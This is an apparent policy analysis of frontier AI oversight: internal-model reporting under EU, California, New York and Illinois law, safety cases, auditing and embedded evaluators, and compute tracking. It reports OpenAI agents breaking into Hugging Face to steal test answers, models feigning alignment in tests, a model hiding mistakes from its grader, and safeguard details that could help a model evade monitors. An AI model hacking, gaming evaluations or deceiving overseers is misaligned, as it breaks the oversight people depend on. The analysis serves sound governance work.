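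Guidelines from the European Commission also count some internal use as placing a model on the market, according to the law firm Freshfields. *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?*, from the law firm Weil, gives two examples. The Act applies if a financial company's staff use an in-house model for investment recommendations, because the model is essential to the service clients receive, even though they never see it. The Act doesn't apply if employees use a model to draft internal reports, since this affects no outside service and no individual's interests. A model that helps to write its own successor falls somewhere between these examples, because it may be essential to a future product but no customer depends on its work today.

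The question became more pressing after the Hugging Face breach. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". If OpenAI was only testing that model, the exemption's wording favours the company. If staff also used it for their work, the Act would cover it under Apollo's reading. OpenAI is best placed to know how the model was used.

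There is also some doubt about when the duties begin. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run and that the duties apply from then on. Apollo, however, lists pretraining among the exempt activities. The two positions are compatible if a company must account for a model's training only once the model is on the market, but then the Act would not guarantee regulators any information during training. Companies that sign the Code go further by agreeing to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including before a model reaches the market.

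Even then, Kwon and Casper expect European regulators to learn little about an internal model, because they would mainly receive the company's general safety framework. The detailed Model Report is due only when the company places the model on the market. This expectation fits poorly with Kwon and Casper's own use of Recital 97. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the company should owe the detailed report too.

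### Fixed checks on a changing model

The second gap concerns timing. Customers want a product that stays the same from one week to the next, so companies release models in distinct versions. Inside the company, this consistency matters less, so engineers can change a model continually or make several variants that develop in different directions.

Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January. Every day in February, its engineers fine-tune the model (train it a little further on new data), connect it to more tools or change the work they give it. By March the model may be able to do far more than it could in January. But the company need not report any of these changes separately if it judged each one too small to matter, under criteria it wrote itself. The next quarterly summary comes later and gives only an overview, and the model continues to change after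 it.

For example, suppose each working day's changes raise the model's success rate on a hacking test by half a percentage point, and the company has promised a new assessment after any change that raises the rate by at least five points. No single change would trigger an assessment, but after February's 20 working days the rate would be ten points higher. If the company had to compare each version with the one it assessed in January, it would have to do a new assessment on the tenth working day.

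Regulators could therefore solve part of the problem by setting a fixed point of comparison. California has taken a small step towards this by requiring companies to publish their criteria for deciding when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, so outsiders can at least see whether the criteria are lax. The European Code lists events that should prompt a new assessment, such as access to additional tools or an increase in the computing power used to run the model. But a company must revise its safety argument only if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined it, and the company itself makes that judgement.

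### Knowing whom to ask

The third gap is that a regulator may be unable to establish that the law covers a company, which it normally does before demanding information, assessing it and enforcing the rules. Whether the law covers an internal model may depend on the model's training compute, capabilities and uses, but the regulator cannot compel the company to disclose these facts until it has established that the law applies.

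The difficulty is clearest in the federal bill. The Department of Energy could request a developer's code, training data and model weights, which would give it far more information than the state laws' summaries. But officials would first have to know there was something to request. A company could use a very capable model internally for years, in breach of the bill, and officials would find out only if an employee spoke out or the company released the model.

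For the largest developers, the problem is smaller than this suggests, because officials already know without a register that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build frontier models. They don't know which unreleased models these companies have or what the companies use them for. New York's register will identify developers, including less famous ones, but it won't list their internal models. The quarterly summaries help more here, because companies have to send them without being asked.

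### What a useful report would contain

California and New York specify when a developer must report on internal use but give very little detail about what the report should contain. Two proposals from 2026 are meant to fill this gap.

Charnock and colleagues propose questions about a model's capabilities, its uses, its safeguards and the company's rules for staff. Some have numerical answers that officials could follow over time. For example, a company would report how long its models generally work without human direction, from seconds to days, and what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews. It would also report how much of the computing power used to run models internally goes to models that do research and other privileged work. The company would say whether testers have tried to make a model fool its monitors, and roughly how many employees can use the model.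 It would also report scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, after each major update of an internal model or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

Delaney and colleagues want each company to make a "safety case", a structured argument that its internal use is acceptably safe. They organise it around means, motive and opportunity:

- **Means** are the abilities a model would need to cause serious harm and hide it. Evidence includes hacking tests and the share of engineering tasks that the model can complete in the company's own code.
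- **Motive** is any inclination to cause harm. Researchers can look for it by giving a model what appears to be an unmonitored chance to act against the company. The report would also list misbehaviour observed during ordinary work, however minor.
- **Opportunity** depends on the model's permissions, on the monitoring and on how well both have held up in tests.

The company would answer the same questions about employees who might steal or misuse a model, but in a confidential annex, because describing the defences could help a thief. It would also have to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and, if it left out any recommended evidence, explain why.

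Delaney and colleagues expect that arguments based on a model's lack of means will fail first, because models keep improving. Over time, the arguments will depend more on motive, which is harder to measure because some models have behaved well in tests while only pretending to share their developers' aims. A company's reports could therefore become less reassuring from year to year even if its precautions stayed the same.

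A new report would be due within 14 days if the model was riskier than any the company had released and the previous safety case no longer held. Otherwise the company would report every quarter, in case many small changes had added up. This largely deals with the January example, because the company compares the current model with its last safety case rather than with the previous day's version. But the company would still decide whether the safety case holds. The standard for acceptable risk is also relative, in that internal use should not be meaningfully more dangerous than AI systems that are already public. If public systems become more dangerous, a company could meet this standard with a riskier internal model.

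Disclosure can do harm. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company announced a large shift of computing power to internal research, its competitors might feel compelled to do the same. They also warn that details of safeguards could help an attacker, or even a misaligned model, evade them. They think companies can avoid most of this harm by sending the details to regulators or trusted outsiders, publishing only short summaries and, in some cases, delaying publication. They concede that none of these measures removes the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads. Because of that risk, companies with alarming practices have the most reason to describe them vaguely.

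Nobody has yet shown that reports like these lead to better regulation. They do seem feasible, since many of Delaney and colleagues' recommendations follow assessments that Anthropic and other developers already publish. But the state laws require only summaries. Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators also receive the underlying test data and methods, and set criteria for an adequate assessment.

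### California's first year

The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and notes that it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. But Singer and colleagues, one of whom has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, conclude that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, build up its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

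The Hugging Face breach shows why the first of these is necessary. OpenAI's agents broke in to steal the answers to a test OpenAI had set them. The models behaved dangerously before release, which is the kind of event that supporters of reporting most want officials to hear about. But at a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

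The threshold is high because, for most types of incident, something must already have gone badly wrong. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a company generally has to report unauthorised access to a model, or loss of control over one, when it leads to injury or damage. Mission Local, which published Pho's article, adds that the duty covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, and this breach began in an evaluation. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told the site that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable for ordinary hacking, but it is harder to defend when the model itself did the hacking, because such a near miss is a warning about what the next model might do.

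The public learned about the breach from OpenAI and from outside investigators the company chose to let in. OpenAI may also have mentioned the breach in a quarterly summary, but the summaries are confidential, so the public cannot tell. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

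Critics had expected this. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the law binds companies to their own commitments but includes no systematic way to check whether they keep them, so enforcement would have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach in November, after it had become public, as described in LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

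In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or obtaining confidential information. Monitoring would make a reporting duty more useful because companies can only report incidents they notice. But it is also expensive. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and one expert suggested that such a rule could help OpenAI keep its lead over competitors. If the new duty applied only to companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, it would at least spare small ones.

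On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, a state report recommended expanding incident reporting and making companies' automated AI research more transparent (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Because wider reporting alone would still leave officials with each company's own account of events, the report also recommends mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

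## The case for auditors and evaluators inside the companies

California's officials rely on summaries that companies write about themselves, and New York's soon will too. A company may leave out embarrassing information or miss a problem its staff never looked for. Some researchers therefore want outsiders to check the company's account against its records and, if possible, watch the work as it happens.

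Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out this view in the most detail in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They accept that companies have good reasons to keep some things secret and that interpreting the details takes an expert, so publishing more would not be enough to show whether a company's safety claims are true. They propose that independent experts examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors already do for investors. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting manufacturers certify themselves. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work but also stand to gain from more of it.

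### Three ways to let outsiders in

Until recently, a company that wanted an outside opinion on a model usually gave an evaluator access to it shortly before release. The evaluator sends the model questions and tasks, much as a customer would, and typically sees little of how the company trained it. The company decides what to do about the results and, through the contract, can influence what the evaluator publishes.

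A periodic audit examines the company's practices as well as its models. The auditor reads internal records, interviews staff and compares what the company did with what its own policy or the law required. Audits often happen once a year, so the auditor mostly studies decisions the company has already made. The auditor can report a failure, but someone else has to correct it.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for an extended period, with access like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), such evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. They learn of problems earliest, but so far they are there at the company's invitation.

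### What a test of the finished model misses

Suppose that halfway through training, engineers find that a model has learned to hide its mistakes from the software that grades it. They abandon the run and restart from an earlier checkpoint, changing how they reward the model. The second model passes every test. An evaluator who receives only this model cannot know that the first one existed, and so cannot ask whether the change removed the cause or only made the model better at hiding its mistakes. An embedded evaluator could ask while the second run was still under way, but an annual auditor might ask months later, if the company had kept records of the abandoned run and the auditor knew to look for them.

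Outside tests of finished models also miss incidents that happen during training and testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the facts support it here, since the model most involved was for internal research only. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model and what staff do about a worrying result.

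Examining a model does not reveal staff dissent either. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An evaluator who worked alongside the people giving those warnings might have heard about them at the time. An auditor who interviewed staff might have too, though employees may be less frank with a visitor.

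A company may also waive one of its own rules. For example, it might promise to finish a hacking test before staff start using a model, and then a manager facing a deadline might let them start a week early. Even if the test finds nothing alarming, the waiver suggests how the company might treat the rule when more is at stake. Periodic audits are well suited to finding such lapses because the auditor can compare a written rule with a dated decision.

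Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by one of its parts. An auditor might correctly find that the best-known product is well controlled but overlook a riskier internal version. Or the company might protect its public service carefully but leave the stored weights exposed, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards the auditor had tested.

### Four levels of assurance

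The word "audited" can mean anything from a few weeks of questions to years of surveillance. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that every audit report state one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence the audit justifies. They also give very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, plus the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
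| 2: moderate | Months or more | Internal records, staff interviews, repeats of the company's tests | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

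At the first two levels, auditors can find mistakes and negligence, but they assume the company is not trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The second would not be a heavy expense for the companies that state laws call large, since $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million a year.

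In January 2026, the authors considered the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible. To rule out deception, auditors must know they have seen everything that matters, and small actions are easy to hide. For example, an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Finding a secret training run would require compute accounting, which means regular, audited reports of what the company's chips were used for.

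Audit findings also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review slow-changing matters, such as safety culture, once or twice a year, and hold extra reviews after a major training run, a release or an incident. Software would track faster changes. Each certificate would list the conditions it depended on and lapse when one of them changed.

### Illinois's annual audit

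Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it in July. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The law uses California's definition of a large developer.

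The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the law. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must say whether the company has "substantially complied" and must describe any material departure from the requirements and the company's reasons for it. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of them have been given enough authority. The report could reveal that the company waived a rule, and perhaps that it overruled a safety team.

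The audit shares the main weakness of California's law, though, because the auditor judges each company against the company's own safety plan.

The wording also leaves some of the most useful evidence outside the audit's explicit scope. It limits the audit to the section of the law that covers the safety plan, the release reports and the summaries on internal use. The duty to report incidents and the protections for staff are elsewhere in the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that those protections require a company to run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and give its directors quarterly summaries of them. An auditor could ask for these summaries as evidence about internal controls, but the law does not explicitly require the company to hand them over.

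An annual audit is also slow. At the 2026 pace, a leading laboratory would release about seven frontier models between audits. The auditor might discover a bad practice in time to protect people from later models, but would rarely discover it in time to stop an unsafe training run.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them as follows:

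1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

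Unlike most rules about release, the accord covers training. Its fourth layer also lets the outsider report to someone with power over the company's managers. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The text does say that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

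### Evaluators at Anthropic

Earlier that month, Amodei had called on every frontier company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, and had committed Anthropic to doing so. Under his plan, the evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. As a precedent, he cited the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

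Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a six-person team from METR had begun working under these terms. The team works in Anthropic's offices and uses company equipment. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) has since proposed that legislation include auditing and embedded evaluators, alongside limits on the pace of development.

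Employee-like access goes well beyond the first assurance level but falls short of the third, because a third-level auditor could examine any decision in the company and an ordinary employee cannot.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an early indication of what inside access can provide. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That depends on what staff use the models for and how much faster they work as a result, which testing a finished model could not show. The assessment also showed how much an evaluator may have to leave out.

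### What the evaluator may publish

According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. But it can require METR to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list important evidence that it could not discuss.

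Readers therefore received a conclusion without most of the reasons for it. Financial auditors also keep their clients' secrets, but they apply established standards that anyone can look up. METR had no such standards and acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders had to trust METR's judgement where another expert might have disagreed.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and sending disputes over redactions to arbitration. Illinois requires a company to describe and justify what it removes, as far as it can without revealing the secret. But the copy it must send to the state's attorney general is also redacted. An evaluator who has seen the full text can at least say whether the redactions were reasonable, as METR did for an earlier safety document.

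### Who pays

Under the Illinois law, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues think such rules are necessary but too weak, because an auditor may still fear losing the next contract or future access if its report is harsh. They cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. In other industries, a client that provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees may count as a threat to the auditor's independence. An auditor that specialises in frontier AI would find it hard to stay below that threshold, since there are so few companies to audit.

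Funding for independent evaluation could come from insurers, a levy on the industry or a fund run by a regulator. Insurers have a reason to want accurate results, because they pay if they underestimate a risk. There is little evidence about which arrangement would work best, and Brundage and colleagues do not recommend one, but they want auditing kept strictly separate from consulting. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard, because it also helps businesses and governments deploy AI. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

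Personal ties can also compromise an evaluator. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but an evaluator's independence matters more when readers cannot see the evidence.

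### Whether an auditor can stop anything

None of these arrangements lets an outsider halt a training run. An Illinois auditor can recommend improvements, and the state can seek civil penalties for violations. An embedded evaluator can warn managers and later publish a report. SE Gyges objects that the comparison with bank supervision is misleading because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

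A finding can still lead to change without that authority. METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps, and OpenAI now monitors its training runs more widely. Companies have little reason to resist advice about faults they did not know they had. Change is harder to achieve when a company understands a risk and has decided to accept it. An evaluator's main leverage is then publicity, which may come too late and is weaker if the company can remove the details. To add pressure, Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it is withholding.

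### Too few qualified people

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and the British government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. On those figures, the six people at Anthropic would be equal to 12% to 29% of METR's staff, though METR may have grown since.

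This shortage makes the other problems worse. A rule against social ties or recent employment at an AI company might exclude many of the people who know what to look for. Brundage and colleagues suggest compromises, such as barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company while letting specialists with declared interests do narrow technical work. They also suggest recruiting academics and accrediting auditors. Most auditors would work for private organisations, because governments struggle to hire enough experts, but a government-backed body would inspect their work and could revoke their credentials.

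The authors think the existing field could expand enough to cover most developers at the lower assurance levels, but could not yet meet demand for the highest. Illinois's 2028 start date allows some time for hiring. If lawmakers require more audits than qualified people can perform, auditors will be tempted to skip steps, and companies will be able to call themselves audited after a superficial check.

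## The case for tracking and capping computing power

Auditors can examine only what they know about, and there are too few of them to look everywhere. Supporters of compute governance, the use of computing power ("compute") to regulate AI, would start with specialised chips, which are easier to observe. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of these chips, and officials can count them before the model exists. The only other evidence about a model available that early is the company's own forecasts.

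GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* estimates that the compute behind leading AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Belfield (2024) noted in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. He thought another increase of that size was possible by 2030, but it would require tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people uses. Few companies could afford such a project and none could easily hide it, so regulators could concentrate on the five to ten largest.

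Belfield concedes that regulating models by what they can do would be more direct. But officials often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained or even released it, and by then someone may have stolen it. A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. Compute also comes in standard units, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, so two governments could agree on the size of a training run even if they disagreed about its dangers.

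Training is also when counting chips works best. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. So once the model exists, copies could run in many places that nobody is watching.

### How to calculate training compute

Engineers estimate a language model's training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

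Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published both figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

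6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is almost four times the 10²⁵ FLOP above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but only 38% of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which the California, New York and Illinois laws begin to apply. GPT-4, which Belfield puts at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, also falls between the two thresholds.

A regulator could roughly estimate this figure from the size of the data centre and the length of the run, without knowing anything about the model. The European Commission's guidelines describe a second method, which multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 70 days at 40% of their top speed, almost the same as the Llama total.

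### The American reporting rule and what remains

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) introduced the first American reporting duty based on compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Belfield, no company had yet trained a model with that much compute, so the order targeted the next generation of models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security later summarised the order as covering companies "developing, or demonstrating an intent to develop" powerful models with possible military uses, which means officials could have heard about a model before its training began.

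In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to notify it every quarter if they were training a model above the threshold or acquiring a large computing cluster. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) adds that companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm this each quarter, so officials would not have had to guess what their silence meant. The bureau could also have asked follow-up questions, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

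The bureau never finalised the rule, and President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether officials would have used early notice well.

The European threshold remains in force. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and the company may know this before training ends. The duty may not cover a model that the company keeps in-house, depending on how the disputed research exemption is interpreted. The American state laws use their threshold to help define which companies they cover, but don't use it to require notice of training runs.

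### What compute reveals about a model

Notice of large training runs would let officials know which runs exist, how big they are and who is carrying them out. A run's size also gives some basis for forecasting what the model will be able to do, but almost none for predicting how it will behave.

The training that most affects a model's behavior uses little compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer could fine-tune one copy of a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks and another to comply, and their total compute would be practically identical. Officials can thus use a compute report to decide which company to question, but they would need tests, records or interviews to judge whether the model is safe.

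Belfield would therefore make notification a first step. Over time, the company might also have to submit a risk assessment before a large run, with evidence about the abilities it expected, its security and its plans for testing. Auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised reports of chip use to check for unannounced frontier runs. These reports would show whether chips were busy but not what they were computing. This would protect trade secrets, but the auditor would learn nothing about safety from the reports.

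### What weakens the link between compute and capability

Training methods improve every year, so developers need less compute to reach the same ability. Barnett cites estimates that the amount falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today, exactly the American threshold. A year from now, it would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the slowest rate. At the fastest, it would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also well below the European threshold.

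This is a serious problem for a rule meant to catch every model with a given ability, but less so for one meant to give early warning. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better methods let more developers reach a given level of performance and also raise the performance available to everyone. The companies with the most chips can apply the same improvements on a larger scale, so they are still likely to reach new abilities first. Tracking the largest runs would then show where to look for new dangers, even though a fixed threshold would miss more and more of the developers who followed.

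Reinforcement learning complicates the calculation. A model makes many attempts at a task, and training rewards the good ones. The rule of thumb leaves out the compute used to generate and grade those attempts, but it can be counted. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, uses the Commission's chip-based method and includes the 32 chips that ran grading models throughout each stage of reinforcement learning. California's definition of training compute also includes reinforcement learning. Interpreting the total is harder, because an operation used to practise a task may add more or less ability than one used to process text.

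Developers can also get more out of a finished model by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts and choose the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, uses illustrative figures to suggest that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ when it does more work on each answer. Ansari found that the EU threshold, the revoked American order and the British voluntary code impose no duties based on the compute used to run a model. Barnett thinks this gap may be manageable if dangerous amounts of extra reasoning require large clusters, since a regulator monitoring those clusters for training runs could also monitor them for extra reasoning.

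A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability with far less compute than it originally took to produce. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether distillation can help Chinese companies keep pace with much richer American ones. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) puts the American lead at only about four to eight months and attributes much of China's progress to distillation and to methods that American companies discovered.

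Some critics reject compute thresholds altogether. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the researcher Sara Hooker's view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted". Ansari argues that a threshold is a useful first filter but is not enough to regulate AI on its own. The evidence fits Ansari's view better, because the objections concern what a threshold misses, and a training run above it still deserves attention.

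### Compute accounting

A threshold applies to one model at a time, but companies also use their chips to try out new methods, generate data and run the AI agents that do their research. Compute accounting would cover all of this. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a version called "verified compute allocation disclosures". *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) presents it as a first step towards "pacing", or deliberately delaying the development of AI at a given level of capability. A week later, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how it would work.

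A company would first log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours used, the type of chip, when the job ran and who was responsible for it. For a research job, the entry would also identify the code and data. For customer use, it would identify the model and the customer's account, and record how much text was processed and whether the company later trained on that text. The log would also link a research job to any AI agent that started it and to any other jobs it started.

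The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit, because newer chips do more work per hour. It would sort the jobs into categories, partly with AI classifiers and partly by hand. The most important is "capabilities" research, which includes training stronger models, experiments to improve algorithms and data, and any internal use of models that supports this work. Research that improves both safety and capabilities also belongs in this category.

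Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of this category. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, offer one that deliberately labels some harmless work as capabilities research to avoid missing work that speeds up AI progress. It leaves out tasks that need little compute. They reject the simplest definition, which would cover everything a company does, because companies could then no longer use their remaining compute for safety research or for customers, whose access spreads knowledge about what the models can do.

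Next, the company would publish the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks. It would explain its methods, estimate its error rate and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had not counted as capabilities research, so that outsiders could judge the sorting. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include these disclosures in the safety plans they publish under California's SB 53, and later in financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real penalties.

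Finally, an outside auditor would verify the disclosure. According to Lifland, the auditor must confirm both that the chips it can see were doing what the company says and that the company has no other chips in use. The second check is why a company would have to account for all its compute, not just its research clusters.

Dean and Larsen give example figures for a hypothetical company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research.

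| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together make up the capabilities total, which falls from 66% to 20%.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit on research would give companies a strong reason to misreport. They think that with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. That figure is a prediction about a proposed system. If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%, or two-fifths more than it reported.

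### How the accounts would help a regulator

A regulator could use even the published shares to ask useful questions. Suppose a company operates a million chips like those in the earlier example, which provide 336 million chip-hours over two weeks. If 64% goes to capabilities research, that is about 215 million chip-hours, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for three training runs at the American threshold. A regulator who had heard nothing about a new model could ask what the company was doing with so much compute. For comparison, a run the size of Llama 3.1 would use only about 8% of the company's chip-hours over the two weeks.

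This would ease the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, in which a regulator must know that a hidden model exists before it can demand information about it. But the duty to keep accounts would have to depend on how many chips a company uses or how much it spends on them. If it depended on a particular model's properties, the regulator would again have to know about the model before it could demand the accounts.

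A regulator with access to the log itself could ask much more precise questions. If engineers abandoned a training run and restarted it with different rewards, the log would show a large job stopping early and another starting soon afterwards with different code. It would not show the reason, but officials could ask for the test results from just before the run stopped and speak to the engineer responsible.

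The log could also help regulators apply the state rules on internal use, which leave the word "extensively" undefined. Officials could set a limit in chip-hours of internal use and require a new safety assessment whenever a model passed it. The limit would be a crude measure of danger, since a model can do serious damage in a few hours if it has access to the wrong systems. But regulators would know when to ask for an assessment, however the company described the work. The links between jobs would also show whether an AI agent had begun to launch training runs itself, which chip-hours alone cannot show.

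### Capping research compute

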